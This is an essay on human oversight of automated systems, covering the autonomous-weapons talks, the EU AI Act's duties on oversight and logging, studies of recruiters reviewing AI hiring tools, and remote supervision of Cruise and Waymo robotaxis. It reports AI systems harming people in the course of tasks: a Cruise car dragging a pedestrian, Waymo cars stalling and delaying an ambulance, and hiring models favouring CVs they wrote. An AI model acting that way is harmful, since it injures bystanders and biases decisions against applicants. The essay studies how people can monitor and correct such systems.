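The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. It will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the members will review progress that November. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700.

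Even this took a week of difficult talks. The members could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration.

Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the talks. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). JURIST reports that Switzerland argued the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it thought the large number of states in favour had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the decision the lowest common denominator and objected that it delays a ban on autonomous weapons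 aimed at people.

The Swiss are right that the task has advanced, since the group's previous mandate was to collect elements and it must now turn them into an instrument. But the new mandate does not remove the veto, so the states that cut the text in September can do so again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. They could then agree on stronger rules by majority, but the rules would not bind any state that stayed out. Japan argued in 2024 that effective rules require the participation of all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. With Russia, China and North Korea as neighbours, Japan has reason to worry about a treaty that restrains only its members. But a document that all these states accept may do little to restrain them.

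### Foresight, limits in advance and precision

The ICRC holds that the people who use a weapon must be able to foresee and limit its effects. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, its president, Spoljaric (2025), recalled that she and the UN Secretary-General had called for binding prohibitions and restrictions in October 2023. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and for the rest to be restricted to objectives that are military by nature, such as a tank or a warship. A house that fighters have occupied would not qualify, because it is a target only while they use it. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

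Two writers challenge parts of the case for tight restrictions on autonomous weapons. Wood argues that limits set in advance can preserve human responsibility without live supervision. Filler argues that refusing a more precise weapon can itself lead to deaths.

Wood's argument is easier to reconcile with the ICRC's than it first appears, because limits on area, duration and type of target are all set in advance. If a commander understands a weapon and confines it to 20 square kilometres of open sea for half an hour, a court could hold the commander responsible for that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control also allows a commander to be held responsible for a decision made in advance.

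The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado shows how this can go wrong. The software's criteria for classifying a target as a missile were a limit set in advance, but they were too broad. The programmers did not choose where the battery would operate, and the crew did not write the criteria. For Wood's argument to hold, at least one person must know the weapon's limits and where it will operate, and have the authority to decide not to use it.

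Conditions can also change after launch. If refugees enter the area an hour later, even a careful decision by the commander no longer fits the facts. A shorter mission reduces this risk but does not remove it. Limits set before launch are therefore much more convincing for a brief attack at sea than for a drone that spends five hours over a town, where a live link or an early recall would be worth the drawbacks.

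Filler's argument can be strong when an army will attack by some means anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that destroying a radar kills four bystanders on average with artillery and one with an autonomous drone. An army that gives up the drone and keeps shelling causes three more deaths per radar. The United States and Russia similarly argue that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians.

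The comparison depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If the drone is so cheap and quick that the army attacks five radars instead of one, bystander deaths rise from four to five, even though each attack kills fewer bystanders. The higher death toll may still be justified if the extra radars matter enough, but precision alone does not justify it.

Precision also doesn't ensure that a target has been correctly identified. Over Kuwait and at Minab, the missiles apparently hit their intended targets, so more accurate ones would not have saved anyone. Filler's argument depends on the overall rate of wrongful harm, including attacks on the wrong object, in the conditions where the army will use the weapon.

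The ICRC's demand for foresight is strongest here. In the earlier example, a drone that met 40 lorries and misidentified 0.5 per cent of them was expected to make 0.2 wrong strikes. If testers had measured that rate in a desert and it rose to 5 per cent in a town, the expected number would be two, even though the commander had set the same limits. Nobody can rely on Wood's advance limits or Filler's precision without knowing how the weapon behaves in that place.

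The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is harder to defend on foresight alone. Its practical basis is that a person's legal status can change in seconds. Unlike a radar, a soldier can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and then becomes protected. A weapon would have to recognise this as well as tell soldiers from civilians, because shooting someone who is surrendering is unlawful however precise the shot. But if tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, Filler's argument would support using it. The remaining objection would be Article 36's view that human beings should weigh harm for themselves.

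For weapons that attack only objects, the three positions support similar rules. An army would measure error rates in the intended conditions, set narrow limits on each mission and compare the expected harm with that of the weapon it would otherwise use. The December draft includes the first two steps but not the comparison, so a state that claims its autonomous weapon saves lives need not provide figures to support the claim.

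### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference closed, Britain proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

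The promise of permanent human control resembles Britain's 2013 pledge on weapons, which no one could check. Disclosure and independent checks could make the new promise easier to test. Their absence is also the main gap in the Geneva text, which leaves investigations to each state's own procedures.

Each heading needs a definition before it can restrain anyone. "Human oversight" could mean that a person approves every action or that a manager reads a monthly summary. A rule would have to name the decisions that need a person and, as the earlier arithmetic on review time suggests, limit how many decisions each person handles.

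Governments would need to agree on when companies should disclose incidents and to whom. A company could report an incident to a regulator within a day, or mention it in an annual report after customers had suffered. Governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. If an AI agent deletes a database and an engineer restores it within minutes, the harm is small, but the event may reveal a fault that other companies' systems share.

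The important terms of an independent check are who pays the inspector, what the inspector can see and whether a bad result delays a release. An inspector who sees only the documents a company selects can confirm little more than that the documents exist.

The compact would also have to specify whether it covers armed forces. If it exempts national security, as many AI rules do, it would not cover the systems used in Gaza and Iran. If it includes armed forces, Britain would have to persuade the United States and Russia, both G20 members, to accept outside scrutiny of military systems a few months after they resisted a treaty in Geneva.

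Enforcement would be difficult in either case. The G20 has no court, inspectors or power to fine its members, and its leaders' declarations are political commitments adopted by consensus. The duties would become enforceable only if governments wrote them into national law or into their contracts for buying AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

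One argument for this order is that AI companies work across borders, and one country's rules may push them to release products elsewhere first. But a British law with a fixed deadline for reporting incidents would give other governments a working example to copy, and would show what the reports cost before Britain asked the rest of the G20 to require them.

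## The EU's duties of human oversight and logging for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the kind of law that Britain has put off. It is the fullest attempt so far to make human control and operational visibility duties for companies. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the parts on oversight and logging until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. If a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants, the software firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

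### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law covers and that an outside body must check before sale, as with many medical devices. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

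A system's risk class depends on its use, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a very capable one that writes advertising is not. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. A tool that converts every CV to the same layout would probably be exempt, while one that scores the applicants would not. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), AI agents fit this scheme badly because most count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

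Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act will require a supermarket to assign trained people to oversee a program that screens job applicants, but it would not require an army to do so for a program that lists targets, even if the same European firm had written both.

### What the overseer must be able to do

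Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider. In the consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. They can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
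- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A recruiter at the supermarket should therefore know whether the software handles career breaks badly, understand roughly why it ranked somebody 300th, and be able to move that person up. The power to reopen a rejection matters more here than a stop button, which would be more important on a surgical robot.

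Recruiters cannot detect some faults in a hiring system by reading CVs one after another. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) gave language models pairs of CVs for the same candidate and found that the models preferred the ones they had written. In simulated hiring, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted. The provider would have to test for this bias and warn its customers.

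The duty on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough to do that. The article does not require anyone to measure whether this awareness helps overseers catch more errors.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. But police, border and asylum authorities, who can detain someone because of a false match, need not follow the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

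### Who keeps the records and who does the watching

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, follow the system after sale and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for other systems, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the AI Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

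A ranking program could therefore log that a recruiter approved a shortlist at 10:04 without logging whether the recruiter opened any of the CVs. Details like that would be needed to tell a real review from a formality, both in hiring and in the disputed target approvals in Gaza.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty and most of the daily work.

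| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system for oversight and specify the measures | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls |
| Use | Supply instructions | Follow them, monitor the system, and use relevant and representative input data where it controls the data |
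| Faults | Correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |
| People affected | Explain the system's limits to the deployer | Tell workers and their representatives before using it at work, and tell applicants that it is involved |

If the ranking software runs on the provider's servers, the supermarket may control few of the logs, so it would need a contract that gives it access. The supermarket would also be wise to keep records for more than six months, because a pattern of discrimination may take a year of hiring to show up, and the early logs could be gone by then.

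Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources and sets no minimum number of reviewers or amount of review time. A company could comply on paper by assigning oversight to someone who is already busy. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It suggests looking for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

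### Staff time for one employer

Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy. They opened about 24 and saw the rest only as short summaries in a list of results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supermarket chain has 50 vacancies a month and receives 400 applications for each, or 20,000 in total. One recruiter has 150 hours (9,000 minutes) a month to oversee the software. The review-time formula gives 9,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.45 minutes, or 27 seconds, per application. That is little more than the 20 seconds that officers reported spending on each name in Gaza. Spending three minutes on each application would take 1,000 hours a month, which would require nearly seven recruiters, and the chain would save little by using the software.

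A quicker plan is to read the 25 highest-ranked applications for each vacancy and 15 chosen at random from the other 375. The recruiter would then read 2,000 applications a month, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each.

The random 15 are essential because a recruiter who reads only the top of the list will never see a good applicant the software ranked at the bottom. If the software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the lower group, it rejects 375 good applicants a month, and the sample will contain about 15 of them. The other 360 still miss out at first, but the employer learns that something is wrong and can have the list ranked again.

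In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) writes that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Sampling fits that description better than promising to read everything. The software may also bring gains that help pay for its supervision. In two experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI-interview reports passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. *Better Together* suggests that these reports may be especially informative in early-career technical hiring, where résumés reveal relatively little, so a supermarket that is hiring managers might gain less.

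### The postponed timetable

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, fixed the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruitment software;
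- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 all follow this timetable. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to almost every company using AI. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Many of the standards that support the law are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest.

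The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, published in May 2026, state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also say that separate guidelines on the requirements and duties will follow. National bodies can provide some guidance in the meantime, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

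Parliament and the Council justified the delay by saying that missing standards and the late creation of national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* adds that standards make it easier to turn legal requirements into working procedures. This is a good argument for providers, because a firm that designs its logging in 2026 and finds in 2027 that the standard requires something else must rebuild it.

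This argument is weaker for deployers. The supermarket needs no technical standard to name a reviewer, give that person time and authority, and tell applicants about the software. But the supermarket does depend on the provider's instructions, so if only the deployers' duties had started early, employers would have had to supervise products that providers had not designed for supervision.

The delay also harms the public, because applicants will go through such systems without these protections for another 16 months. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

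The rules for older products could make the wait longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A firm therefore has a reason to release its ranking software in November 2027 and then change it as little as possible. Competition may limit this, since a recruitment tool that stays the same for three years will fall behind. The effect will depend largely on which updates regulators treat as significant.

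On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Because the Act sets no minimum review time, a standard on human oversight could in practice decide how much checking is enough. Applicants have as much interest in that decision as software firms but are less likely to have somebody on a technical committee.

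### Do human overseers catch errors?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a suitable person with suitable tools will notice when the machine is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this assumption in recruitment. In the study, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI models that favoured candidates of a particular race. Each participant saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

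Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With advice from a biased model, they chose the group it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. Severe bias made participants only slightly less likely to follow the advice, and HR Dive reports that they still did so about 90 per cent of the time.

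The participants had no real vacancy to fill and risked nothing by choosing badly, so professional recruiters might do better. But each participant could easily have read all five résumés, whereas the supermarket's recruiter could not easily have read all 20,000. The participants had treated the groups equally when choosing on their own, so the bias in the outcome came from the advice rather than from their own prejudice.

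Kaya and Bogers found a case in which oversight helped. They studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list or skip it and search by hand. Kaya and Bogers divided the chance that a woman in the CV database was selected by the chance for a man, so a ratio below 1 means that women were under-represented.

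| Candidates | Women's chance ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top choices, before any review | 0.710 |
| Candidates from the software's list whom recruiters contacted | 0.791 |
| Candidates found by hand when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Candidates found by hand after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.854 |

The top row covers the 37,070 vacancies for which recruiters checked the list; for all vacancies together, the software's ratio was 0.699. Review of the list closed a little over a quarter of the gap between 0.710 and equal chances. Recruiters did better still when they went on to search for themselves, and the combination beat searching by hand alone. (The text of the paper puts that last advantage at 0.063, but the averages differ by 0.041.)

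The recruiters could ignore the software's list and had another way to find candidates. The site also hid candidates' names, photographs and genders from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from earlier decisions, when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

Results were fairer at the stages where recruiters had looked more closely at the candidates on the list. The ratio rose from 0.734 among the candidates they saw to 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods, and the authors think this may explain why the ratios varied from month to month. If so, the recruiters' workload directly affected fairness.

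This evidence also has limits. Recruiters chose which lists to check, often according to how difficult a job seemed, so the two groups of vacancies differed. Kaya works for Jobindex. The study measured gender balance, not whether recruiters found the best people, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. Still, unlike the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the study provides evidence from real work on a large scale.

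People can become worse at overseeing an AI system when the system improves. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The same problem arose with the Patriot missile system. An employer that replaces its ranking software with a more accurate version should therefore test its recruiters again.

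Giving the overseer more help does not reliably solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging answers from an AI system that they knew was usually right. In one, participants could search online to check long answers by GPT-4, and half also received the model's own guidance on how to research its claims. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is far from easy. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the difficulty may grow as errors become rarer and harder to spot.

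Older research in other fields supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 cockpit study in which people with automated advice cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

In these studies, human oversight works better under some conditions than others, so they do not support a general claim that it works or fails. The share of errors that reviewers miss, a term in the earlier formula, can be very high when they see only the machine's advice and a short list. It falls when they have time, independent information and a different way to do the job. Article 14 secures their power to override the machine, but it does not secure any of these three conditions.

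### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, made the best-known case against such rules in 2022. He examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that people could not do what the policies expected of them, and that by assuming they could, the policies made flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseer.

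Green had tested the first point in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, also described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone.

Green's remedy was to move from human to institutional oversight. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises it, an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the decision would need democratic review and approval.

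Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a guard against risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The Act also includes some of the kinds of institutional checks Green wanted. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, and some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A named overseer also gives rejected applicants someone who can reverse the decision, which is useful even if the overseer misses most errors unaided.

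The evidence since 2022 supports only part of Green's argument. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues is strong evidence that a person can pass on a machine's bias while appearing to check its output. Wilson also quotes a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said that they did not reject applicants without human review, which is the kind of assurance Green distrusted. Jobindex, however, shows that people can reduce a system's bias under good working conditions, so it would be a mistake to drop human review and rely on approval in advance.

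An employer could find out which case it resembles by placing CVs that its own staff consider strong near the bottom of some ranked lists and counting how many the reviewers select. This would take a few days' work and would give regulators a measure of what Article 14 calls "effective" oversight. The article does not expressly require such a test, but a standard could.

Counting rescued CVs would still miss a bias that appears only across thousands of decisions. New York City instead requires audits. According to *BiasLab*, its Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public. An audit can show a pattern that no recruiter would see in one shortlist, but it doesn't help an individual the software has misjudged, so an employer has reason to use both audits and human review.

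Auditors also need data about the people affected. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many applicants' gender from their first names. The 2026 amendments let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias, but do not require them to check for bias.

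## Remote supervision of driverless cars: Cruise and Waymo

A driverless taxi that needs a person's advice may have to wait for it in the middle of a junction while traffic builds up behind. Two incidents in San Francisco tested how taxi companies handle this problem. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along the street without a person approving the movement. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, requested human confirmation so often during a power cut that many stood still and blocked the roads.

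### What a remote assistant can do

A driverless car steers, brakes and avoids collisions by itself. When its software cannot interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The software then accepts or rejects the advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Edward Markey that its assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and that a lorry that gets no reply should pull over safely. Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026).

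Waymo described its arrangements in a letter to Markey in February 2026. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. An assistant takes a request from any car, usually deals with it in seconds, and returns to a common pool, so nobody watches 43 cars at once. Some requests are only about whether the cabin is clean. In most cases the software resolves the issue before the assistant replies. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Its members can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though they had never done so outside training.

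The assistants are therefore in the loop only for decisions that the software refers to them. If the software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty, it sends no request, and nobody is assigned to notice the mistake.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car travelling at about 19 miles per hour. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

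Exponent, an engineering consultancy, worked out why a Cruise car kept moving after it hit a woman. Its analysis is attached to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state bodies that license robotaxis. The car's sensors had lost track of the woman just before the impact, so the software registered a side collision. For that kind of collision, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped for good only when the software detected that one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others.

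Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Only 8.8 seconds passed between the impact and the final stop, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by programming its cars in advance to stay still after any collision until a person had checked around and under them. The main drawback would have been a blocked lane.

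### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company briefed the mayor's office, the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials had a better connection, saw the whole video and discussed the dragging at length.

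Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. It criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Cruise's written reports were worse, because a bad connection could not explain what they left out. Its report to NHTSA the day after the crash omitted the dragging, although the form required a description of events after the impact. A second report, ten days after the crash, omitted it too. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that the 30-day report did mention it. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit. In its order of 24 October, the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

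Cruise's top managers left and it cut about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in the CPUC case and offered to settle for $75,000. In September 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, as *The Verge* reported in *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Two months later Cruise admitted a criminal charge, agreed to pay another $500,000 and accepted three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The fines were very small for a company of GM's size, but losing the permit shut Cruise out of its home market and, for a time, halted its whole driverless service.

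Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is still open to argument. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and GM, said the evidence did not establish that employees had intentionally misled regulators. But Cruise later accepted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission deserves more weight because it went against Cruise's interest, though companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

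The car had recorded the crash, and its nine-camera video was available inside Cruise by 2.14 a.m., less than five hours later. Officials still depended on the company to send it and to point out what mattered. The EU's logging duties alone would not have changed this, because they leave the logs with the companies. A stronger rule would require operators to send the raw video and sensor record to the regulator automatically after any crash that injures someone. The operator could add its account later, and an investigator could compare the two.

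### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise's reports were due under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which covers crashes in which an automated system was running at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, operators and manufacturers must report such crashes if they kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* also lists crashes that set off an airbag.

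NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five calendar days to report rather than one day, according to another Mondaq article. They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent version. It was inviting comments on the reporting duties until 25 June 2026.

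Dropping duplicate reports does the public little harm. The longer deadline would have made no difference in Cruise's case, because its staff knew the facts within hours and left them out anyway. The delay could matter when a crash exposes a fault that every car in the fleet shares, because the other cars may carry passengers for four more days before the regulator hears of it.

The order is also limited to crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything need not appear in the federal data.

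### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the company had programmed them to ask a remote assistant for confirmation in some cases, a precaution from its early days on the road. Cars that asked waited at the junction until they got an answer.

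Records that Waymo and the city later filed with the CPUC show how the evening went:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo recalls some cars because its own depots have lost power; 911 dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car |
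| 5.28 p.m. | City staff first call the hotline about that car |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again to ask when help will come |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and crews had to retrieve it in the rest. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

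*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold; one call lasted 53 minutes. The city logged 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that busy staff left many more unrecorded. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road.

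There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

### How a harmless check became a bottleneck

Waymo plans its staffing from records of how often cars send requests, by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works well when the requests have unrelated causes, such as a blocked street in Phoenix that has no effect on cars in San Francisco. It works less well in a power cut, when hundreds of cars request help at the same time for the same reason.

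The review-time formula shows the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars share 20 assistants and that each check takes half a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour:

20 assistants × 60 minutes ÷ 800 requests = 1.5 minutes per request

That is three times as long as an assistant needs, so the cars hardly wait. During the power cut, each car needs a check after every ten minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, that would be 4,800 requests an hour:

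20 assistants × 60 minutes ÷ 4,800 requests = 0.25 minutes per request

The assistants now have half the time they need. They can answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other ten. At any moment about 400 cars are blocking the road, although the assistants are working properly and the cars are following their programming.

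Doubling the staff to 40 would just about meet the demand, but 20 of them would have little to do on almost all other days. If the cars instead needed a check only once in 50 minutes of driving, the original 20 assistants would have 1.25 minutes for each request and the queue would disappear.

A real queue can be worse than this because the cars can block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first rather than answer each request as if the car were alone. The surge also delayed Waymo's answers to people trying to report the problem on the emergency hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.

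Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, since nearly an hour passed between the surge at about 5 p.m. and the suspension of service. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it tracks in real time how busy its assistants are, and that it will offer fewer rides, call in more staff or move work to another centre if necessary. A limit of this kind restrains the service by tying the number of cars on the road to the number of people able to help them.

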